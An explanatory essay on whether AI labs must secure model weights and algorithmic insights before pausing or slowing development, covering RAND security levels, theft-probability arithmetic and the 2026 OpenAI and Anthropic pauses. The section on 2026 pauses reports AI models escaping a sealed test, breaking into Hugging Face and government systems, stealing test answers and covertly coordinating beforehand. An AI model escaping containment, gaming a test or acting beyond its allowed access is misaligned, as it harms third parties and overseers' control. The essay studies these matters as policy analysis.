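# Lab Security as a Precondition for AI Pauses and Slowdowns

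## What a slowdown is and what a rival could steal during one

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies train the most capable AI models, and each new model raises safety questions before researchers have finished answering those about the last. One proposed remedy is a slowdown, in which developers deliberately reduce the pace at which they make models more capable, to give safety work time to catch up. The companies tend to call this "pacing". But competitors may keep going, and some may steal from the companies that slow down.

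Suppose one developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. It stops training stronger models and uses its researchers and chips to make the current one safe. In the second month, the rival's hackers copy the file that holds this model. The developer had counted on nine months of safety work but has had less than two. The rival has made no promise to slow down, and if it has enough chips, it can run the model almost at once and use it to build a better one.

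### Who slows down

One developer can slow down alone. OpenAI partly did so in the summer of 2026, after one of its models broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI also paused some work on a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

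A government can also slow every developer in its country, or an alliance can slow those in all its member countries. Domestic competitors then don't fall behind each other, and the gap that matters is with the nearest developer outside the country or alliance. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked for something close to this when they signed a statement asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

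The widest kind of slowdown is an agreement between rival states. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project wants a "verified slowdown", meaning that each side can check whether the other is keeping its word. Under such an agreement, the time for safety work comes mainly from the other side's restraint. Stolen weights still matter, because they would give a hidden head start to a party that cheats, or to one outside the agreement.

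Estimates of how much time each version might gain are guesses. In one commonly cited set, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated two to nine months for a leading company acting alone, one to three years for an effort led by the US government, and about ten years for strong international cooperation. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the international case and at 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Those percentages are one researcher's judgement, and the extra time doesn't account for all of the difference between them, because the scenarios also differ in political will.

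### Stopping, or going more slowly

A pause is a slowdown in which work to raise the frontier, the highest capability anyone has reached, stops for a time. Many proposals ask for less than a pause. Under the plan in *AI 2040*, progress continues at what *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls a "more historic pace". In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable way to either slow down or temporarily pause, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

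During a full pause, the leader's best model stays the same, so a thief who copies it in any month is level with the leader until the pause ends. If development only slows, a stolen copy goes out of date as the leader builds better models, but each new model can also be stolen.

Some plans mix the two. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*. One option in the roadmap, called "China match", has American companies advance only as fast as China would by its own efforts. The companies might never stop completely, but they would still use up much of their advantage.

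### Leads, and what it means to spend one

A lead is the time a rival would need, without theft, to match the leading developer's current best model. Nine months is a realistic figure. Models whose weights anyone can download, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, have trailed the best closed models by six to twelve months in recent years, according to *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. That gap is only a rough guide, because it already reflects whatever the followers learned by copying and a rival may have a better model it has not released.

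Spending the lead means working on safety instead of advancing further, while rivals catch up. The roadmap describes how a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead might do this. The company keeps advancing until its models can automate both AI research and the continuing work of making AI safe. It then stops and spends most of its remaining lead making those models trustworthy enough to take over that work. It saves the rest because the models will need some lead time of their own afterwards. The company waits this long to stop because stronger models get more safety work done per month.

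That timing creates a security problem because the pause begins just when a copy of the model would be most useful to a rival, who could use it to automate research too.

The usable lead is the part that a developer can spend before a rival catches up, whether by its own work or by theft. If *L* is the lead and *T* is the time until a rival steals the model, the usable lead is whichever is smaller:

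usable lead = min(*L*, *T*)

In the opening example, *L* is nine months and *T* is under two months. Theft of the model itself sets *T*. Most other leaks shorten *L* by helping the rival catch up sooner.

### What can leak

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are the asset a thief could profit from fastest, since stealing them avoids the whole cost of training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, the thief would then need only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which might be inferred from the weights. But weights are also the easiest asset to guard. They form a single file, terabytes in size for a frontier model, and a developer can keep it on a few machines and watch what leaves them. The report counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its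 time leaked permanently.

Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train better models with a given amount of computing power. They sit in code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen weight file works immediately but is a single model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later builds. The thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method, so the benefit comes more slowly, but it can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Leaks of insights are harder to stop than weight theft because an insight may fit into a short conversation, which limits on file transfers won't catch. The main defence is to let researchers learn only what their own project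 requires.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival can pose as an ordinary customer and collect answers in bulk without breaking in, but it then needs a training run and ends up with an imitation of the model. Developers can cap the number of queries per account and look for suspicious patterns. They can also keep the model to themselves, which prevents most distillation but loses them the revenue from customers. Anthropic has asked for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", as the programmer Simon Willison noted in 2026.

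A rival can also gain from people who have worked at or with the lab. A researcher who takes a job with a rival brings years of experience, including knowledge of what did not work, though the new employer has to turn that into a model before it gains anything. An insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access, including contractors and outside evaluators, may also take files. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) gave the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Vetting and narrow access rights reduce the danger, but a lab cannot erase what a former employee remembers.

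### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of how well a developer protects its weights nearly always use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways an attacker could get a developer's weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one class and includes the requirements of the levels below it.

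| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of one operation | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources but good access | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
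| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Under the SL4 measure, the size of the weights helps the defender. If the hardware let out one megabyte per second (an invented figure), a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to steal, and somebody might notice in that time. The same limit would not prevent the theft of a training trick that fits into a few lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore drew up a parallel set of five levels for insights. A developer can score high on one scale and low on the other.

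The security level a slowdown requires depends on the rival. SL3 should stop a competing company that resorts to industrial espionage. Stopping a government that has made the theft a national priority requires SL5, the highest level in the table. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. Work toward it has continued, and a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. Thiergart informally estimated in 2025 that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

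### Protection is a matter of odds

None of the five levels guarantees security. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the attackers each level is meant to stop, and for SL5 it says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. The experts it interviewed disagreed about the upper levels, with some thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker and others thinking no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

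Time also works against the defender. RAND's estimates of whether an attack would succeed refer to a single operation, and the chance that at least one succeeds goes up with the number of attempts. RAND reckons that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 type in a year, though not all against one target. If the chance of theft in any one month is *p*, and each month is independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft within *n* months is

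1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the risk of theft were 1% a month, to use an illustrative figure, the chance of a theft would be about 9% over a nine-month pause, 30% over three years and 70% over ten. Security that looks tolerable for one company's short pause may therefore look poor for a long international slowdown, even if a model stolen early in a ten-year slowdown would be well out of date by the end. In practice, each month's risk also depends on what happened in earlier months, because defenders fix vulnerabilities and intruders learn more about a network the longer they are inside it.

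Imperfect security is still worth having, and the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much time it adds. If the monthly risk of theft is 20%, a developer with a nine-month lead has on average about three and a half months before a theft or the end of the lead, whichever comes first. Cutting the risk to 5% raises the average to about seven months.

The developer may not know which case it is in. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, so a developer could slow down for months without knowing that it has already lost its lead.

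People take four positions on this problem. Those who put security first argue that a developer should not pause until it can keep a determined state from stealing its weights, because pausing earlier only gives that state more time to steal them. Those who would slow down first reply that when a rival's progress comes mostly from leaks, slowing the leader also slows the rival, which makes an early slowdown "basically free", in the words of the roadmap's summary. Supporters of verified agreement think that if each side can see what the other is training, inspection can replace much of the secrecy that would otherwise be needed. Others believe that no pause can be secured, because weights, ideas or people will get out whatever a developer does.

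## The case that security must come before a slowdown

People who put security first usually want a slowdown too. They want developers to be able to stop when stopping would help most, and they think a developer has no such option while a rival can copy its model. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Making a very capable AI safe takes time, and much of the work can only happen once such an AI exists or nearly exists.
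2. A leading developer has that time only while it leads.
3. Theft of its best model removes the lead at once.
4. Security strong enough to stop a determined state takes years to build.
5. Developers must therefore start building it well before the slowdown that will depend on it.

### Why safety work depends on a lead

The best-known version of this argument comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and then improve so quickly that they could go from roughly human ability to well beyond it within months, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner suggests that developers may have to delay by six months during the explosion to get more assurance that their systems are safe, or move a large share of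 their chips to alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend). A country with a two-year lead could do that, but one with a two-month lead would almost certainly race on for fear of what its rival might do first.

An earlier essay, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, reached a similar view from a model of technological races. In that model, the leading project invests in safety only if it is far enough ahead to feel secure. Espionage shrinks its lead and probably makes the competitors more hostile to each other, so people who care about safety have a reason to oppose it even if they don't mind which lab wins.

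Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies and governments. If Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in the US and China will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects whichever side is behind to take less care. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it stands to benefit from the comparison.

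Most of this argument is reasoning about incentives, and the events of 2026 only partly fit it. OpenAI paused training that summer even though it had strong competitors. But it did so after a serious incident, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that OpenAI lost only weeks to months in total to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A narrow lead may allow a short pause after an accident and still be too small for the six months Aschenbrenner has in mind.

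### What a theft would take away

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, would do little for China. The worry is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because a rival that had been far behind could use a copy to overtake the leader by skipping precautions. Aschenbrenner argues that even if the US stayed ahead because it was faster in other ways, its lead would shrink from one or two years to one or two months, leaving no time for safety work.

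Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, a publication that follows developers' safety practices, considers AIs that help a company as much as making all its employees work ten times faster. If a rival can steal these AIs immediately, Stein-Perlman argues, the developer can't give safety much priority without the rival overtaking it. Stein-Perlman estimates that the AIs would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because chips matter more than labour. Even so, each month the developer spent on safety would give a well-equipped thief about three months of progress at the old pace.

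Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic insights need strong protection years before weights do, because developers are already working out the methods that their most powerful models will use. He estimated that stealing these methods would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. Such leaks shorten a developer's lead before any pause begins, so even a developer that protected its weights perfectly could have little time for a pause.

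### Why the work can't wait for the pause

Estimates of how long strong security takes are rough, but all of them are longer than the present lead over Chinese models. Aschenbrenner wrote that securing weights probably takes many years, because it requires new hardware, differently designed data centres and repeated testing. Stein-Perlman thinks that reaching SL5, the level meant for the most capable states, in less than a couple of years would probably cost too much, but describes this as an impression from conversations with security people. According to a summary of the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, SL5 could take five years of research and development. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the lead at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

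If a developer with that lead started its pause and its security programme on the same day, its rival would catch up more than a year before the security was ready. According to Aschenbrenner, a country in this position can either press ahead and in effect hand its most powerful models to China, or wait for an emergency security programme and risk losing its lead. If it waits, it spends much of the slowdown on security instead of alignment.

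Stein-Perlman proposes that companies prepare enough to switch to SL5 quickly when they need it, rather than run at SL5 now. AI will probably speed up some security work a great deal, so companies should start with the work it won't speed up much and the groundwork that lets it do the rest. This weakens the claim that security takes years, but companies still have no reason to put off the slow parts.

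Aschenbrenner doubts that companies can protect model weights on their own. One security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority. Bringing the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. Governments can vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison, and their agencies know far more about how states attack. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) likewise want Washington to treat these companies' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to move in this direction, but Dubach's review of his forecasts, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response he predicted.

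Strong security also slows research, so a company that moves to SL5 has to some extent begun to slow down. Aschenbrenner calls the situation a tragedy of the commons, in which each company acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off. A company that gives up 10% of its speed for security may lose ground to competitors that don't, but the US as a whole would do better to keep 90% of its speed than to lose its entire advantage to theft. Stein-Perlman agrees that a company acting alone would become less competitive, and adds that companies can't easily prove how secure they are, so each will worry that the others are skimping on security. Strong security therefore requires coordination, much as a joint slowdown does.

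The history of the atomic bomb is Aschenbrenner's main evidence for starting early. In the autumn of 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi finished measurements showing that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His fellow physicist Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early in 1941, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly in Heidelberg and concluded that it wouldn't work. The German project had no published result to check this against and chose heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. The secrecy helped because it came before the Germans had made their choice. But it covered a single finding that few people knew, and it is much harder to keep a state from obtaining a file that a company's machines use every day.

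### How much time better security buys

A simple calculation shows how much the order matters. Suppose a developer starts with a lead of *L* months, thefts occur at a constant monthly rate *h*, and a theft ends the lead. The chance that nobody has stolen the model by month *t* is then e^(−*ht*). Adding up these chances over the length of the lead gives the average usable lead:

expected usable lead = (1 − e^(−*hL*)) / *h*

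The rate *h* is slightly higher than the chance of theft in a given month. The difference is negligible when *h* is small, but a rate of 30% means a 26% chance. The formula includes part-months because a theft can happen at any time. Counting only the whole months before a theft would give slightly lower figures.

Every theft rate in this table is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one. Nine months is the top of Chhabra's range for the lead, and 18 months is roughly what Chhabra thinks it would be if Chinese developers could not distil American models.

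| Assumed monthly theft rate | Average usable lead, *L* = 9 months | Average usable lead, *L* = 18 months | Chance of no theft in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1 months | 3.3 months | 7% |
| 10% | 5.9 months | 8.3 months | 41% |
| 1% | 8.6 months | 16.5 months | 91% |

Doubling the developer's lead adds less than a week of usable lead if the theft rate is 30% a month, but almost eight months if it is 1%. At the 30% rate, the average usable lead can't exceed 1/*h*, or 3.3 months, however far ahead the developer is. Anthropic believes that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing gaps in the controls on chip exports. By this arithmetic, these measures would add much time for safety only if the weights are already well protected.

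Averages may even make the poorly protected developer's position look better than it is, because some safety projects are of little use until they are finished. If a project takes eight months, the chance of finishing it before a theft is 9% at the 30% rate, 45% at the 10% rate and 92% at the 1% rate.

Security improvements made during the pause come too late to help much. Suppose that a developer with a nine-month lead begins its pause with a theft rate of 10% a month and reduces it to 1% at the end of the sixth month. This raises its average usable lead from 5.9 months to only 6.1, because there is a 45% chance that the model has already been stolen by then. If the rate had been 1% from the first day, the average would have been 8.6 months.

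Riggs (2024), *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, is a forum post about what developers should do once AI makes research ten times faster. One commenter thought the post gave too little weight to security. The commenter argued that by the time AI speeds up research that much, developers need enough protection that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. The commenter considered this roughly equal to SL5.

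Setting e^(−24*h*) equal to 0.8 or 0.9 turns the standard into a monthly rate, *h*, of about 0.9% or 0.4%, respectively. With a nine-month lead, the developer would have 8.6 to 8.8 usable months on average, losing less than two weeks to the risk of theft.

But the gains shrink as security improves. Cutting the rate from 30% to 10% adds 2.8 months to a nine-month lead, and cutting it from 10% to 3% adds another two months. Going from 3% to the commenter's standard adds less than one month. For a pause of this length, the formula strongly supports making large improvements early, but it supports waiting until a developer has fully reached SL5 much more weakly.

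### What the formula leaves out

A theft of weights may not end the lead, because the thief also needs chips. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If a theft erased only half of the remaining lead, a developer with a nine-month lead and a 30% theft rate would have about six usable months on average instead of three. Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up in computing power too, because it builds power plants much faster than the US. The more a lead depends on computing power, the less urgent it is to protect weights before slowing down.

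The formula also assumes that the theft rate stays constant and that pausing doesn't affect it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts, and that American security only had to improve faster than the attacks on it. The commenter on Riggs's post expected that developers might need protection beyond SL5 soon after reaching it. If attacks intensify as models become more valuable, a developer that calculates its usable lead from today's theft rate will overestimate it. A pause could raise the theft rate by giving attackers months to work on the same target, or lower it by freeing staff to work on security.

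Rivals can also make progress in secret, and Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves. If a developer thinks its lead is nine months but it is really six, then at a theft rate of 1% it has 5.8 usable months on average instead of the 8.6 it expected. At a rate of 30%, it has only about ten days less than it expected, because theft would probably have ended the lead before the rival caught up on its own.

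A larger gap in the argument is that the formula estimates how long a developer can pause but doesn't compare pausing with carrying on. A developer that keeps training with weak security can also lose its model, and that model will be stronger. The premises therefore support building security early, but not, by themselves, putting off a slowdown until the security is ready.

Supporters of that conclusion also have to argue that an early pause uses up time that would be worth more later. This is plausible if stronger models do more safety work per month and if the greatest danger comes during an intelligence explosion, but it assumes that the lead will still exist by then. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) shares Aschenbrenner's fear of a stolen automated researcher, but argues that it makes no sense for the US to let the companies advance the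 frontier until they can withstand a state's hackers. On this view, stronger models have to wait for security, so a slowdown begins immediately.

### Where the other three positions disagree

People who want to slow down first can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion that security must come first. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as other countries can steal most of it. Parrack treats this as a reason to slow down, because a slower pace gives companies time to improve their security.

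Supporters of a verified agreement argue that if both sides verifiably stopped, both would have time for safety, whichever one led. Aschenbrenner considers such a treaty fanciful while the race is close. In the 1980s the US and the Soviet Union could reduce their nuclear arsenals safely because each kept thousands of weapons, so cheating would have gained neither side much. With AI, he argues, a few months of secret work might give the cheater a decisive advantage, so neither side could resist the temptation. He therefore thinks the US should secure its lead first and offer China a deal once it is clear that the US will win.

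*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that this story helps create the race it describes. Drawing on work by Nathan Sears, it argues that governments failed to deal with several existential threats in the 20th century because they treated them as matters of national defence rather than as dangers to all of humanity. If American officials treat AI labs as weapons programmes, China has more reason to do the same, which would raise the risk of theft and make an agreement harder to reach.

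People who think that no pause can be secured reject the fourth premise, which assumes that strong enough security is possible if developers start in time. Another commenter on Riggs's post, who had worked in formal security, thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in daily use for two years against an attack on the scale that SL5 is meant to withstand. The commenter wrote that the isolation companies would need would "basically shut them down", and that whoever did without it would take the lead. The commenter would rather prepare for what happens after a theft, but doubted that companies would do even that, because they would first have to admit that their defences were likely to fail.

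## The case for slowing down before the labs are secure

If a thief can copy a company's best model, the thief can benefit from each new model the company builds. People who put security first conclude that the company should protect its models before it slows down, but others see the same risk as a reason to stop building stronger models until it can protect them.

### Every new model is something to steal

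METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave similar advice in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* told developers to secure their weights "before developing even more powerful models". Many company safety policies at the time centred on testing a model before its public release. Such tests help when the danger comes from customers, but a thief can take a model the company has never released.

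METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than a release. If customers misuse a model, the company can withdraw it, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them. A pause therefore only limits how capable a model a thief can get, and doesn't protect the models a company already has.

This reasoning applies even without a race with China. METR was worried about anyone who might do harm with a stolen model, and it compared AI to pathogen research and nuclear technology, where developers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

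Harjas's version of the argument, from December 2026, responds to American companies' frequent claim that they must move fast to stay ahead of China. Harjas replies that their secrets are too easy to steal for the lead to last. The post cites the startup Hacktron, which broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts, and argues that a state's hackers could easily steal the company's secrets. Copying terabytes of weights unnoticed would be much harder than taking over two accounts. The argument is stronger on timing, because each month of progress without better security brings companies closer to losing a model that can do AI research by itself.

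### Four ways to slow American developers

The most detailed plan for acting on this view is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a post from August 2026. It proposes four rules that the US government could impose on domestic companies. AI Futures Project would start with the simplest rule and work towards the better but harder ones, using only one of the two in the middle.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use their computing power only for external inference, which means running existing models for customers, and leave any spare chips idle. They would keep earning money but could not train stronger models. Their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company might use the pause to stockpile training data. The project treats this rule as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation.

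A looser rule would let some development resume. At least 70% of computing power would go to external inference and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of whatever they ran on the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with all its competitors. Because foreign competitors would benefit too, auditors could let companies withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's architecture.

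Alternatively, a rule could bar companies from using an AI model in their AI research until nine months after it finished training. The rule would have the largest effect if AI began to speed up research sharply. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the training of its successor.

The hardest rule to set up is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might set the limit at 1% a month. The project reached this figure by assuming three leading companies, a target of about 40% for the total risk of an AI takeover, and 18 months at full speed between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At 1% a month each, the three companies would together reach about 42% over those 18 months. If slowing down stretched the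 period to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total of about 60%, and the government would have to lower the limit to just under 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%.

Weak security is a reason to prefer fixed shares of computing power to the risk cap. AI Futures Project would generally rather slow down late, when stronger models can help with safety work, whereas fixed shares gain most of their extra time early. But it adds that if protection against theft and distillation is weak, spending longer at lower capability levels might be good, because rivals then have less to take. Under the risk cap, a company could advance quickly whenever its own operations looked safe, and the assessors would find it hard to account for what a rival might do with a stolen copy.

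### How a slower leader could end up further ahead

The project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. That would mean China advancing at one-third to two-thirds of the usual pace.

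It also suggests that slowing down while rushing to improve security could give the US a *larger* lead once AI reaches superhuman levels. A simple example shows when this would work. Suppose an American company needs 12 months at full speed to build a model that automates AI research, and its Chinese rival is six months behind. If security is weak and the rival steals the model as soon as it exists, racing gives the company no lead at all. Now suppose that the company slows down and finishes the model only when its security is ready, after *S* months. The rival still has 18 months' worth of progress to make. If it keeps up a fraction *p* of its usual pace and steals nothing in the meantime, it needs 18/*p* months, so the company's lead when it finishes is

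lead = 18/*p* − *S*

A negative number in the table means that the rival gets there first.

| Rival's pace during the slowdown | Security ready after 18 months | After 24 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 months | −6 months | −42 months |
| 75% | 6 months | 0 months | −36 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 12 months | −24 months |
| 33% | 36 months | 30 months | −6 months |

If security takes two years, slowing down beats racing as long as the rival drops below three-quarters of its usual pace. AI Futures Project estimates that the rival would drop to between one-third and two-thirds, but that estimate is for a complete halt by American companies. In a slowdown, those companies would keep producing better models for the rival to copy, so the rival would move faster than that. If security takes five years, which is one estimate for SL5, the slower company loses its lead in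 every row. The case for slowing down is therefore much stronger if companies wait for protection they can reach in about two years than if they wait until they can stop a state's top-priority operation.

The example also assumes that the company keeps its current model safe from theft while it works on security. In the case where security takes 24 months and the rival moves at half pace, the company moves at half pace too, so a rival that stole its latest model at any point would finish at the same time. Slowing down would then give the company no lead, but it would still delay the dangerous model by a year, which everyone could use for safety work.

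In August the project's members all wanted an aggressive slowdown by the time AI fully automates software engineering, which their median forecasts placed between 2027 and 2030. Some thought starting at once was clearly good, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. By 1 December, in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the project had come to favour pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious about an agreement.

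### What happened when developers paused in 2026

The first pauses followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI described as "even more capable", broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a vast open collection of AI models and datasets (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). They had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) explained that stealing the answers to their test was easier for the models than solving the problems. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. Later details made it look worse. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the company's AI agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

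This was an escape by AI models rather than a theft of one, but the two problems overlap. A thief may be able to get in through the same weak points, and a model that can break out of one company's systems could help somebody break into another's.

On 7 August OpenAI announced a second concern in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the July breach, had "critical" cyber abilities. According to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026), a critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

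OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. Most research and product work continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI gave the breach, Astra and rapid progress in its internal research as reasons. It had also already committed in its safety policy to pausing once a model reached the critical level, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted.

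The company did improve security in that time. It isolated risky workloads from each other and from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing access to its systems. New monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Most of these measures are meant to contain models, but tighter access and better logs also make theft harder.

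On 25 September OpenAI began a second pause, suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models without giving a date for resuming, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). Its models had meanwhile got into four Australian government systems and published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Four days after the suspension, OpenAI released a new model that it had rated critical for cyber risk.

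Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported another case. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time of the announcement. The next day, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners.

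During the pause, Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Its main work against weight theft came earlier, in a company-wide effort that began in April. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, stopped developing most new features, and took some researchers off training. Anthropic made its weights more secure without a general halt to training, but the work took time from research and products, which slowed the company somewhat.

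The delay that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November comes closest to the policy METR recommended. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company could extend the delay if its progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. It is too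 early to tell how much the company's security will improve.

A six-week pause in pretraining also delays progress by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland reports that the median delay to dangerous capabilities in AI Futures Project's model is only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway, and outsiders have little way of checking.

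These episodes show that leading companies can stop selected training for weeks, improve their defences in the meantime and go on releasing models. They are much weaker evidence about theft, because neither company's August announcement measures how much harder its weights had become to steal, and an intrusion during a pause might stay hidden for years. None of the pauses was long or complete enough to show whether Chinese developers slow down when American ones do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes "a good first step" in an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). But he objected that the companies had decided on them ad hoc and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

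### A rival that keeps going

The main objection to slowing down first is that a rival with its own research programme will keep advancing. Chinese developers have such programmes, and *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 they were trying to catch up on AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported in November that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That month the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but did not call for a slowdown. If Chinese companies come to rely on their own models for research, American restraint will slow them less.

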